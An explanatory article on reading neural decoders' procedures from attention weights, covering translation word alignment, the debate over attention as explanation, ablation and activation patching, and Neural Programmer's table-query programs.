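# Reading a Neural Decoder's Procedure from Its Attention Across Steps

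## Decoders, attention weights and interventions

A neural decoder is the part of a neural network that produces a result in a sequence of steps, each depending on earlier ones. Translation systems, networks that answer questions about tables, and the language models behind chatbots all have one. A step can be one operation, such as adding up a column, or one token (a word or a piece of a word). In reasoning models, which write a text called the reasoning trace before their final answer, a step can be a whole sentence of that trace.

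At every step, these decoders compute attention weights, which set how much the step draws on each available item. Anyone who can run the network can print the weights, but a procedure inferred from them, such as picking the price column, filtering the rows and then counting them, can be wrong. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) trace a long dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's output at all. They conclude that the weights suggest hypotheses which only an experiment on the network can confirm.

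### Two kinds of decoder

A recurrent decoder carries a state, a vector (list of numbers) that it updates at each step. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) describes one that translates English into French. A separate network, the encoder, first gives every English word a vector that summarises the word and its surroundings. Before producing each French word, the decoder scores every English word's vector against its current state, converts the scores into weights and takes the weighted average of the vectors. It then computes a new state from the current state, the previous French word and this average, and uses the new state to predict the next word.

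*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) dropped the recurrent state. Its transformer decoder still writes one token at a time and takes each token back as input, but it keeps a vector for every position and revises these vectors layer by layer. Within a layer, several attention heads run in parallel, and each moves information between positions. A mask prevents any position from drawing on later ones. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The original design had six layers and eight heads per attention block.

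Each head and each feed-forward network adds its result to the position's running vector, so information can also pass through a layer unchanged. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed that a head does two separable things. One set of learned matrices determines which positions it draws on, and another determines what it copies from them. The attention weights show which positions the head draws on, but not what it copies.

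### From scores to a weighted average

In a transformer, the position that needs information supplies a query, a vector that stands for what it is looking for. Each available item supplies a key, which the head compares with the query, and a value, which is the content the head passes on. The score of an item is the dot product of query and key (multiply the entries pairwise and add up), divided by the square root of the vectors' length. The softmax function then turns scores into weights:

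weight of item i = exp(score of i) / sum of exp(score) over all items

The results lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. These are the attention weights. Take the query (1, 1, 1, 1) and three items whose values are single numbers:

| Item | Key | Dot product | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | 10 | 6.7 |
| B | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | 20 | 4.9 |
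| C | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 100 | 9.0 |

The head's output is the sum of the last column, about 20.6. Item C has the smallest weight but makes the largest contribution because its value is large. In real models, some heads do the reverse and put heavy weights on items that carry little information (attention sinks). A list of weights therefore doesn't fully describe even a single head at a single step.

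### What a weight can select

In the translation decoder, the weights fall on input positions, but other networks place weights on operations or earlier results. In *Neural Programmer*, Neelakantan, Le and Sutskever (2015) gave a network a short list of operations on tables, including sum, count and "greater than". At each step, the network spreads weights over these operations and over the table's columns. The rule-learning system of Yang, Yang and Cohen (2017), in *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning*, stores the result of every step in a memory. One set of weights selects which stored results the next step starts from, and another selects the relation it applies to them. "Mixing weight" is the broader term for any number that sets how much of an operation, source or stored result goes into a step's output.

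All these weights can be used for soft or hard selection. Soft selection computes every option and blends the results according to their weights. If the sum of a column is 50, its count is 4, and the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the blend is 45.4, which neither operation returns. Hard selection takes the option with the largest weight and returns 50. Soft selection suits training because gradient descent requires the output to change smoothly with the weights. Neelakantan and colleagues train with soft selection and switch to hard selection at test time. Yang and colleagues use soft selection throughout because they treat the weights as degrees of confidence in different rules.

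Under hard selection, the list of selected operations is the program that the network ran. Under soft selection, the network runs a weighted mixture of operation sequences, and the list of top-weighted operations is only one of them. That sequence's share of the total weight falls quickly as steps are added. If five successive steps each put 0.9 on one option, the sequence of top options carries 0.9 to the fifth power, or 0.59, of the total weight.

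### Readings, and what makes one testable

A reading is an explicit procedure that an observer infers from the attention weights. "The head looks at the relevant word" is too vague to count as a reading because no output could contradict it. A testable reading specifies which inputs it covers and predicts what the model will output on new ones, including its mistakes. It is faithful if its outputs match the model's on every input it covers, though in practice researchers check a sample.

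Several procedures may produce the same outputs. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained small transformers on strings of equations whose letters change meaning from one string to the next. Suppose a string contains dc = c and dp = p, and the model must then complete dp again. It can copy the earlier answer, or it can apply the rule that d leaves every letter unchanged; both give p. Todd and colleagues therefore tested each procedure on sets of strings that could not be solved by easier ones, such as copying. A good reading also has to predict which component inside the network will change the output if someone alters it, and what the new output will be.

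### Steps that do no work

Many decoders run for a fixed number of steps, even when a problem needs fewer. Neural Programmer has a "reset" operation, which selects every row of the table again, partly so that it can express programs shorter than its step count. Anyone interpreting the procedure has to identify which steps are idle, and steps can be idle in different ways. The toy program below starts from the list 3, 1, 2 and returns 6.

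| Step | Operation | List afterwards | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Double every number | 6, 2, 4 | needed |
| 2 | Add 0 to every number | 6, 2, 4 | no-op |
| 3 | Store the length of the list as n | 6, 2, 4 | unused |
| 4 | Sort the list | 2, 4, 6 | redundant |
| 5 | Return the largest number | – | needed |

A no-op step leaves the decoder's state unchanged. An unused step produces a result that no later step reads, such as n here. A step is redundant if removing it doesn't change the output, so no-op and unused steps are both redundant. Sorting is neither a no-op nor unused, because it changes the list and step 5 reads the sorted list. It is still redundant, because the largest number is the same in any order.

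An observer can spot the no-op by comparing the state before and after it, and the unused step by checking that no later step puts weight on n. Neither check works for step 4, the sort. The final step puts all its weight on the sorted list, and only deleting the sort shows that it did not matter.

These categories are less distinct in real decoders. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero unless a mask forces one, so "unused" in practice means "used very little", and item C above shows how a small weight can mislead. A step's status also depends on the input (sorting the list 1, 2, 3 changes nothing) and on the other steps. For example, if a program sorts a list twice and then returns the first item, removing either sort leaves the output unchanged, but removing both may not.

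### Removing a component or a connection

Ablation removes a component, such as an attention head, or replaces its output with zero or with its average over a dataset. If performance falls, the model depended on that component for those inputs, but the result does not show what the component contributed. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that, for the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a head's output may reflect the language of the sentence, the landmark, or the fact that the sentence is about a location, and that ablation removes all of this at once.

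A null result is even weaker evidence, because some models have backup heads that take over when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backup heads compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution, so the experimenter would see only the remaining 30%.

Attention knockout is a narrower intervention that blocks attention from chosen positions to chosen positions by setting the scores to minus infinity, just as an ordinary transformer hides later tokens. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, applied it to prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple". They blocked the last position from attending to the subject's tokens over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the model's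 answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words of the prompt cut it by 35–45%, with the largest drop at earlier layers. This suggests that information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last position before information about the subject does.

*VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of robot-control models, reports that information can bypass a single blocked layer through the running vector, so its knockouts also block a window of neighbouring layers together. A positive result shows that something the model needs travels along the blocked route, but it doesn't identify what that is. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) states this limit for its own experiments.

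Knockout also raises the remaining weights, because they must again sum to 1. Blocking item C in the example raises A to 0.731 and B to 0.269, and the output becomes 12.7. Setting C's value to zero leaves the weights unchanged and gives an output of 11.5. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) compared the two methods on the start marker in a robot-control model. Blocking the score disturbed the attention layer more on average but changed the robot's final action less on all 15 starting states, so effects at one layer are evidently a poor guide to effects on the final output.

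### Copying values between runs

Activation patching copies an internal value from a run on one input into a run on another. In the usual method, as Heimersheim and Nanda describe it, a researcher chooses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", and saves the internal values from one run. The researcher then overwrites a chosen value in the other run with its saved counterpart and checks whether the answer moves from one city towards the other. Everything the prompts share stays constant, which makes patching more specific than ablation.

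The usual measure is the indirect effect. Let the clean input be one on which the model shows the behaviour, and the corrupted input one on which it does not. For head h in layer l, Todd and colleagues define

IE(l, h) = P(target | corrupted input, output of head (l, h) copied from the clean run) − P(target | corrupted input)

where P(target) is the probability of the answer under study. They looked for the head behind copying by patching each head in turn on 200 strings. One head had an average indirect effect of 0.91, and no other exceeded 0.08. On its own, that head's output was nearly enough to produce the copied answer.

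Copying clean values into a corrupted run tests whether a component is enough to restore a behaviour, while copying corrupted values into a clean run tests whether the behaviour needs that component. The answers can differ. Suppose a component fires only when both of its inputs, A and B, are correct. Restoring A alone then has no effect, but corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If either input is enough, restoring A alone restores the behaviour and corrupting A alone does not break it. A patched component in a late layer also carries the results of every earlier layer, so a successful patch there does not show where the computation happened.

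Causal abstraction uses patching to test a whole procedure. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y, stores the result at some location, and then adds z. Suppose the network runs on (1, 2, 3), but its value at that location is replaced with the value from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the prediction holds for every pair of inputs, and a matching test succeeds for the location of z, the procedure is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that each change to one of the procedure's variables has a counterpart inside the network with the same effect. This test is stricter than training a classifier to detect x + y in the network's internal values, because a classifier can find information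 that the network never uses.

### Replacing a component with a rule

A reading of a single head can be stated as a rule, such as "put all the weight on the previous token". The direct test is to replace the head's attention weights with the rule's and run the model. If the behaviour survives, the rule is good enough for that head's job on the inputs tried. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts survival under a simpler replacement as strong evidence when it comes together with successful patching, a destructive ablation and transfer to new examples. The ablation is an essential control because any rule would pass the test if the model did not need the head.

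A looser test leaves the model intact and compares its results with what the rules could solve. Todd and colleagues wrote five procedures in Python and found that together they could solve 84.7% of strings where copying was impossible, averaged over string lengths, against 87.3% for the model. These similar totals don't show that the model uses the procedures, because it may have solved the strings some other way. One of the five, which chains equations together, accounted for 16.9 points of the 84.7%, but the model scored only about 60% on strings built to test that procedure.

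### States the model never meets

Each of these interventions can put the network in a state that no ordinary input produces. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports this as an argument for ablating with values from another real input rather than with zeros or averages. But real values can also produce unnatural states, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show with a simple geometric case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If a model's natural states fill a disc of radius r around the origin, combining the first coordinate of the natural state (r, 0) with the second coordinate of the natural state (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc. Sometimes this difference doesn't affect the rest of the network. In other cases, the unnatural state activates a pathway that is inactive in normal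 use, and the network gives the expected answer for the wrong reason.

To test how well researchers could detect interventions that depend on silent pathways, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models, so they knew which interventions used them. On a pronoun task, two common measures of the distance between the altered state and natural ones did worse than chance, scoring 0.21–0.46, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A better check is to keep later units within the range they show in ordinary runs and see whether the answer stays the same. It scored 0.82–1.00 when the planted pathway pushed single units out of that range, but only 0.39–0.70 on the three larger models when every unit stayed within it.

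In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share reached about 30% on a grammar task when an optimiser searched for an effective intervention. The optimiser could not use the main directions of variation or the direction already known to carry the signal. The danger seems greatest when an optimiser chooses the intervention, and smaller when activity is copied between two similar prompts. In either case, the check could miss a pathway whose units all stay in range.

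## Word alignment in translation decoders

Word alignment matches each word of a translation to the source word or words it translates. Older statistical translation systems computed alignments as a stage in their pipeline. The 2014 decoder of Bahdanau and colleagues had no such stage, but its attention weights, printed as a grid with one row per French word and one column per English word, closely resembled an alignment, and many researchers came to treat them as one.

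### How the weights give an alignment

In this decoder, a step is one output word. The score of source word j at step i is

score(i, j) = v · tanh(W s(i−1) + U h(j))

Here s(i−1) is the decoder's state just before it produces word i, and h(j) is the encoder's vector for source word j. The matrices W and U and the vector v are learned, and tanh maps each entry to a value between −1 and 1. Softmax then turns each row of scores into weights. The network learns to score source words from pairs of translated sentences, without being given correct alignments, and this scoring is trained along with the rest of the network.

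One of the published grids shows "European Economic Area" translated into French as "zone économique européenne", which reverses the word order. Bahdanau and colleagues printed the weights as shades of grey, so the numbers below are illustrative, but they follow the pattern in the grid.

| Output word | European | Economic | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| zone | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| économique | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
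| européenne | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

For "zone", the decoder skips two words and puts most of the weight on "Area". Its state then includes information from "Area", and the largest weight moves back one word at a time, to "Economic" and then "European". The natural interpretation is that each output word translates the source word with the largest weight in its row.

Another phrase in the same paper fits this reading less well. The model translated "the man" as "l'homme", and the row for "l'" had weight on both English words, which makes sense because the French article depends on the noun that follows. Bahdanau and colleagues saw this as an advantage over strict one-to-one alignment. They judged the alignments by eye from four grids, three of them for randomly chosen test sentences of moderate length.

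### Comparisons with other alignments

Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, compared attention weights with human alignments of 508 German–English sentence pairs. They trained two recurrent decoders, one of which fed the result of each attention step into the next. They treated the source word with the largest weight for each target word as the aligned one and measured the alignment error rate, which is 0 for perfect agreement. The rate was 0.60 without the feedback, 0.37 with it, and 0.31 for GIZA++, a standard statistical alignment program.

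On average, 54% of the attention weight fell on the words that human annotators had aligned. The share was 68% for nouns, 49% for verbs and 36% for particles such as "off" and "up". The decoder nevertheless predicted verbs better than nouns, which suggests that the remaining weight was not simply misplaced. For verbs, much of it went to adverbs (including negation), auxiliaries, subjects and objects, all of which can affect the choice of an English verb. Ghader and Monz concluded that the decoder needs this extra context. That is plausible, but their evidence is correlational because they did not change any weights to test the effect.

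*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) compared attention with the output of an automatic aligner, fast-align, in six translation directions. In five of them, the source word with the most attention weight was the aligned one 72.5–78.0% of the time, but from German to English it was the aligned one only 14.9% of the time. In the German–English sentence printed in the paper, all the weights seemed to be off by one position, although this system's translations were good. Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation and had seen equally large mismatches with other training data.

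Anyone reading that grid would have matched almost every English word to the wrong German one. The decoder could still translate because each word's vector also reflects the words around it, so the vector of a neighbouring word may well contain what the decoder needs.

An alignment can also be wrong because the decoder computes its attention weights before it chooses a word. If two candidate words at the same step translate different source words, the same weights cannot be right for both. In *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) therefore read each word's alignment one step later, when that word is the decoder's input. They applied this to ordinary transformers without retraining them, and combined the alignments from both translation directions.

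| Alignment error rate (%) | German–English | French–English | Romanian–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights read when the word is output | 28.1 | 16.0 | 30.9 |
| Weights read one step later | 17.9 | 6.6 | 23.9 |
| GIZA++ | 17.8 | 6.1 | 26.0 |

The improvement depends on picking the right layer. When Chen and colleagues averaged the attention weights over all layers instead, the later reading had an error rate of 45.5% for German–English. So a transformer's attention weights can contain a good alignment that the most natural way of reading them misses, though this doesn't show that the decoder relies on that alignment.

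### Position or content

English and French have similar word order, so a grid of weights for this pair is often close to diagonal. A decoder could produce such a grid by matching words, or merely by counting positions. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding How Encoder-Decoder Architectures Attend*, found a way to separate the two. They split every hidden state into three parts:

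state = temporal component + input component + remainder

The temporal component is the average state at a given position across many sentences. A word's input component is the average of the states that follow that word, after subtracting the temporal component from each. In the simplest networks studied, the attention score is the dot product of a decoder state and an encoder state. Each state is a sum of three components, so the dot product expands into nine terms. If the product of the two temporal components dominates, the attention weights are nearly the same for every sentence.

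In one task, the network replaced letters with their places in the alphabet, turning B, A, C, A, D into 2, 1, 3, 1, 4. The temporal term alone reproduced the diagonal grid. When the network outputs 3, it attends to C because C is third in the input, and it would attend to any other letter in that position. The letter's identity matters only afterwards, when the network turns the retrieved content into an output. When the output order was reversed, the temporal components still accounted for the attention pattern, but one sequence of them ran backwards. When the task was to sort letters alphabetically, the right position depended on the letters themselves, and the temporal term was negligible.

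Tasks closer to language fell in between. For artificial commands ("run left" becomes "LTURN RUN"), the temporal term made up more than 77% of the score. In English–French translation its share was much smaller, and none of the nine terms dominated. Position mattered most near the start of a sentence, before differences in word order and length between the two languages had built up.

Two networks can translate the command "run twice" into "RUN RUN" with different attention weights. In a recurrent network, the encoder's vector for "twice" is close to its vector for the preceding verb, so the decoder can retrieve "run" from the position of "twice". A network without recurrence cannot do this, and its decoder attends to "run" itself. Both networks got at least 98% of words right. Someone reading only the first network's attention grid could easily conclude that "twice" was the source of a RUN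 and miss that the vector at that position already represented the verb. Aitken and colleagues studied simplified networks, and only suggest that transformers may behave similarly.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Outside translation, researchers were explaining classifiers by highlighting the words with the largest attention weights. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if the highlighted words were responsible for a prediction, moving the weight to other words should change the prediction. They trained recurrent networks to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another, then overwrote the attention weights and left everything else fixed.

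For one negative film review, the original attention weights highlighted "waste". An alternative set highlighted "was", and the output stayed at 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 positive. Randomly shuffling the review's weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. Jain and Wallace then used an optimiser to search each example for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the classifier's output by no more than 0.01. For many examples, the difference it found was close to the maximum possible. The main exception was the task of detecting diabetes in hospital discharge summaries. A few words strongly indicate the positive cases, and changing the weights in those cases did change the prediction.

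They also compared the weights with how much the output changed when they deleted each word. On film reviews, the rank correlation was only about 0.3, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation with a second measure of importance, based on gradients, was 0.37, but it rose to about 0.65 when they replaced the recurrent encoder with one that processes each word separately. Much of the mismatch therefore seems to come from the encoder. As in the German–English decoder, the weight on a word's position reflects more than that word.

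Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but not their experiment with swapped weights. A network learns to compute its attention weights along with the rest of its parameters, and overwriting them by hand disconnects them from those parameters. Because Jain and Wallace searched separately for each example, they had not shown that any trained model would produce the alternative weights. The search was also easy, since an average film review in their data has 179 tokens and the optimiser could adjust 179 weights to preserve a single number. Finding a second explanation also does not show that the first one is false.

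In their own experiments, they first checked whether the models needed attention at all, since shuffling weights that a model doesn't need reveals little about attention. Setting all weights equal lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy, at most 1) only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a news dataset, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on a diabetes dataset.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained a network to give the same predictions as the original with different attention weights, which meets their objection to swapping. On IMDb film reviews, one such network scored 0.905, against 0.902 for the original, with attention weights that differed by 0.615 on a scale that ends at 0.69. The example-by-example search had found still larger differences for the same change in output. To test whether the alternative weights were as informative as the original ones, they imposed each set on a simpler model that processes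 every word in isolation.

| Weights imposed on the simpler model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simpler model on every task, and the adversary's weights hurt it badly on three of the four, so trained weights evidently contain information about which words matter. But Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that the adversary's success also supports Jain and Wallace's central point, that a set of weights does not establish that the model reached its prediction because of the words those weights highlight.

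### The same test on a translation decoder

These experiments did not cover translation, where swapping attention weights should be more likely to change the output, because the decoder chooses among tens of thousands of words at every step. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, ran the test on a recurrent German–English decoder. In one sentence, the decoder translated "verfügbar" as "accessible", with most of the weight on "verfügbar". When they removed that weight and gave the largest share to "alle" ("everyone"), the decoder still produced "accessible".

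That example is not typical of content words, which have a meaning of their own. At each step, Moradi and colleagues tried shuffling the attention weights, making them equal, or removing the largest one. At least one of these changes left the output unchanged for 68% of function words, such as "the" and "of", but for only 21% of content words. Giving the source word with the largest weight a weight of 1 and the rest 0 preserved 83% of content words, while setting all weights to zero preserved none.

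Moradi and colleagues concluded that attention cannot reliably explain a translation decoder's choices. Their results seem to support the alignment reading more than that conclusion suggests, at least for content words, where the most heavily weighted position is usually enough and moving the weight elsewhere usually changes the output. However, the 21% is a lower bound because they tried only three replacements, and they too overwrote weights by hand. For the end-of-sentence marker, the output stayed the same 94% of the time, so the weights reveal little about why a translation stopped too early.

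### Where the question stands in 2025 and 2026

A language model that translates has no separate encoder. The source sentence is part of the prompt, and the same attention heads must also process the instructions and the words already translated. Researchers now look for the few heads that align source words with their translations. *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026), a system for simultaneous speech translation, scores every head in a Gemma model by how often the source word it weights most is the correct one, and keeps the best eight for each language pair. Even so, in a set of test probes, an average of only 17% of the attention went to the source text, and 81% went to other parts of the prompt. The system uses only the weights on the source text. *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner* (2025) likewise found that some heads in a speech-recognition decoder track word boundaries, and that adding too many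 others makes the alignment worse.

Heads that matter for translation may have other functions. *Translation Heads* (2026) examined five heads that an earlier study had ranked as the most important for English–Chinese word translation in Llama-2-7B, and classified four of them as heads that identify the output language. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) studied four models on 50 kinds of ambiguity that context can resolve. They found that a head's average attention to the relevant words did not necessarily track the model's performance, and they suspect that several heads can perform the same function.

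*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes the wider dispute as unresolved and notes that most of the early evidence came from encoder classifiers. Some newer evidence from language models is discouraging. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied models told not to use a particular word. At the moment of decision, the forbidden word in the instruction received 1.1% of the attention when the model failed and 1.2% when it succeeded, and "Do not" received 0.6% in both cases. These are averages over all heads, so individual heads may still have differed.

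Researchers still use attention weights as partial explanations, but they are now more likely to check them. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), for example, predicts which laws apply to a court case and treats the most heavily weighted sentences as the explanation, then deletes those sentences to see whether the prediction changes.

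## Neural Programmer: a table query read off step by step

A translation decoder puts some weight on every source word, so pairing each output word with one source word leaves out the weight on the others. Neural Programmer avoids this problem at test time because it uses hard selection, and the list of its choices is the program that produced the answer. Neelakantan and colleagues tested the original version on artificial tables, where it answered about 99% of questions correctly in most settings. In *Learning a Natural Language Interface with Neural Programmer* (2016), Neelakantan, Le and colleagues adapted it to WikiTableQuestions, a set of about 22,000 questions about Wikipedia tables.

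### Four steps and fifteen operations

In Neural Programmer, a step is one operation on the table. A recurrent network first reads the question. Then, at each of four steps, a component called the selector computes two sets of weights, one over 15 operations and one over the table's columns. The weights depend on the question and on the state of a second recurrent network, the history network, which tracks earlier choices.

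Each step passes its result to the next through the row selector, a list with one number per table row. The number is 1 if the row is selected and 0 if it is not. All rows start at 1.

| Operation | Result | Uses the earlier row selection? |
|---|---|---|
| select | rows whose entry in the column matches a phrase in the question | no |
| most frequent entry | rows with the column's most common entry | no |
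| >, <, ≥, ≤ | rows whose entry passes a comparison with a number from the question | no |
| reset | all rows | no |
| argmax, argmin | the selected row with the largest or smallest entry | yes |
| first, last | the first or last selected row | yes |
| previous, next | the rows directly above or below the selected ones | yes |
| count | answer: the number of selected rows | yes |
| print | answer: the column's entries in the selected rows | yes |

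During training, every operation runs at every step, and the new row selector is a weighted sum of the results. For row i,

new selector(i) = Σ a(op) × b(col) × result(op, col, i) + Σ a(op) × result(op, i)

where a and b are the weights on operations and columns. The first sum covers the eight operations that modify the row selector and need a column, and it runs over all columns. The second covers first, last, previous, next and reset. Count and print contribute nothing to the row selector and write to the answer instead.

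Suppose all three rows of a small table are selected, and the operation selector assigns 0.8 to "last" and 0.2 to "reset". The new row selector is 0.8 × (0, 0, 1) + 0.2 × (1, 1, 1) = (0.2, 0.2, 1), and counting the rows at the next step gives 1.4. Under hard selection, only "last" runs, so the row selector is (0, 0, 1) and the count is 1.

Training with hard selection failed, and Neelakantan and colleagues suspect this was because the network had to search among millions of programs for each question and almost never found one that earned a reward. Soft selection worked even though the training data contained no programs, only questions, tables and answers. But an answer can be ambiguous. If the answer is 3 and some cell contains a 3, the network might have to count rows or print that cell. The training objective favours whichever of the two is already closer to the right answer, so training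 can reinforce a program that reaches that answer by the wrong route.

In 2016, a single Neural Programmer model answered 34.2% of the test questions correctly, compared with 37.1% for a parser that relied on hand-written rules. An ordinary recurrent decoder that wrote out the answer directly scored 8.9% on a development set limited to shorter inputs. *MoCA-Agent* (2026), a system in which a language model writes a Python program for each question, has since scored 81.4% on the same test set.

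### Reading the published programs

Neelakantan and colleagues printed 11 programs that gave the right answer. Four of them show most of what a reader has to watch for. The columns are in brackets.

| Question | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| how many games had more than 1,500 in attendance? | reset | reset | ≥ (attendance) | count |
| what opponent is listed last on the table? | last | reset | last | print (opponent) |
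| who had more silver medals, cuba or brazil? | argmax (nation) | select (nation) | argmax (silver) | print (nation) |
| who was the next appointed director after lee p. brown? | select (name) | next | last | print (name) |

The first program keeps the games with an attendance of at least 1,500 and counts them, although the question was about games with "more than 1,500". The answer was right for this table, but the program would give a wrong answer for any table that includes a game with exactly 1,500 spectators, so this reading can be tested on such a table.

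In the last program, "select" finds Brown's row, "next" moves one row down, and "last" keeps the last of the selected rows. With only one row selected, "last" has no effect. If Brown's name appeared twice, "next" would select two rows and "last" would pick the lower one, which may not be the right successor. Neelakantan and colleagues note that this program is reliable only when "select" matches a single entry.

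The effect of "reset" depends on where it appears in a program. In the first program, all rows are already selected when the two resets run, so they change nothing. In the second program, "reset" follows "last" and selects every row again, which erases the result of step 1.

Spare steps are common. Every program has four steps, but in about 73% of the development questions that the model answered correctly, the program used at most two kinds of operation besides "reset".

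### A backward check for unused steps

Neelakantan and colleagues point out that some of their programs are longer than necessary, but they do not give a procedure for finding the steps that do no work. The following check is a derivation from their definitions of the operations, and it applies to programs that end in "count" or "print":

1. Start at the final step and mark it as used.
2. If the step just marked uses the earlier row selection, mark the step before it as used too, and repeat.
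3. If it does not, stop. Every earlier step is unused.

In "last, reset, last, print", the check starts at "print", which uses the row selected by the second "last". That "last" uses the rows selected by "reset". "Reset" does not depend on the earlier selection, so the check stops there and the first "last" is unused.

In "argmax, select, argmax, print", the check stops at "select", which finds the rows for Cuba and Brazil in the whole table regardless of the first "argmax". No later step uses its result either, so the first "argmax" has no effect on the rows that follow. Someone reading the program from left to right might miss this and try to explain why the network began by looking for the largest entry in a column of country names.

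Neelakantan and colleagues say that every operation except "select" and "most frequent entry" works only on the selected rows. Under the formulas in their appendix, however, the four comparisons also ignore the earlier selection. A program that selects the rows for Cuba and then the rows with more than 10 medals would therefore lose the first condition. The original version of Neural Programmer had an "and" operation for combining conditions, but the later one does not.

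The check assumes hard selection, since under soft selection a "reset" with a weight of 0.9 erases only part of the earlier result. It also covers only the table operations. An unused step can be safely deleted from the finished program, but preventing the network from choosing that step could change what it selects later, because the history network still receives the choice.

### A step that only looks idle

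Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, trained their own copy of Neural Programmer and found that it often chose "reset, prev, max, print" for tables of Olympic medals. (They write "prev" for "previous" and "max" for "argmax".) "Prev" moves the whole selection up by one row, so when all rows are selected, it leaves every row selected except the last.

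An invented medal table shows why that can be useful:

| Nation | Gold | After reset | After prev | After max (gold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The program prints "Norway", but without "prev" it would print "Total". The backward check correctly marks "prev" as used, because "max" works on the rows that "prev" leaves selected. If a table has no total row, "prev" removes a real competitor, and the answer is wrong whenever that competitor has the largest value.

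A used step can still be redundant. For the question "which nation earned the most gold medals?", the network chose "reset, prev, first, print". The check marks "prev" as used here too, because "first" uses its selection. But "prev" only removes the last row, which cannot change which row comes first in a table with two or more rows. Mudrakarta and colleagues write that this program found the right nation because the answer was not in the last row and the table was sorted by gold medals. By the definitions, only the sorting matters, at least when the table has more than one row.

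### Tracing an operation back to the question

The program shows that the network answered the gold medal question by taking the top row, but not what in the question led to that choice. Neural Programmer computes attention weights over the words of the question, but those words also reach the selector through the final state of the recurrent network that reads them. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, warn that attention weights don't fully capture a word's influence whenever the word can affect the output by other routes.

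They proposed integrated gradients, which assigns each part of the input a share of the output. The method compares the actual input x with a neutral input x′, the baseline. It moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line and adds up how sensitive the output F is to each part along the way:

share of part i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

A small example shows why the whole path matters. Let F rise linearly from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stay at 1 after that. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the ordinary gradient attributes nothing to x, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1. Along that path, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the integral, which averages the slope over the path, is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in output.

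The shares always sum to the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral by computing the gradient at 20 to 300 points, and recommend checking that the shares add up to this difference. They acknowledge that the method does not describe how parts of the input interact or what logic the network applies to them.

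Mudrakarta and colleagues used an empty question as the baseline and left the table unchanged. For the gold medal question, "gold" contributed 0.98 to the probability of choosing "first". The word "most", which should have called for a maximum, contributed −0.62, but other parts of the input outweighed it. The largest contribution, 1.96, came from column scores that the system computes beforehand by matching the question with the table. The contributions sum to 0.99, so the probability of "first" rose from close to 0 with the empty question to close to 1 with the real one.

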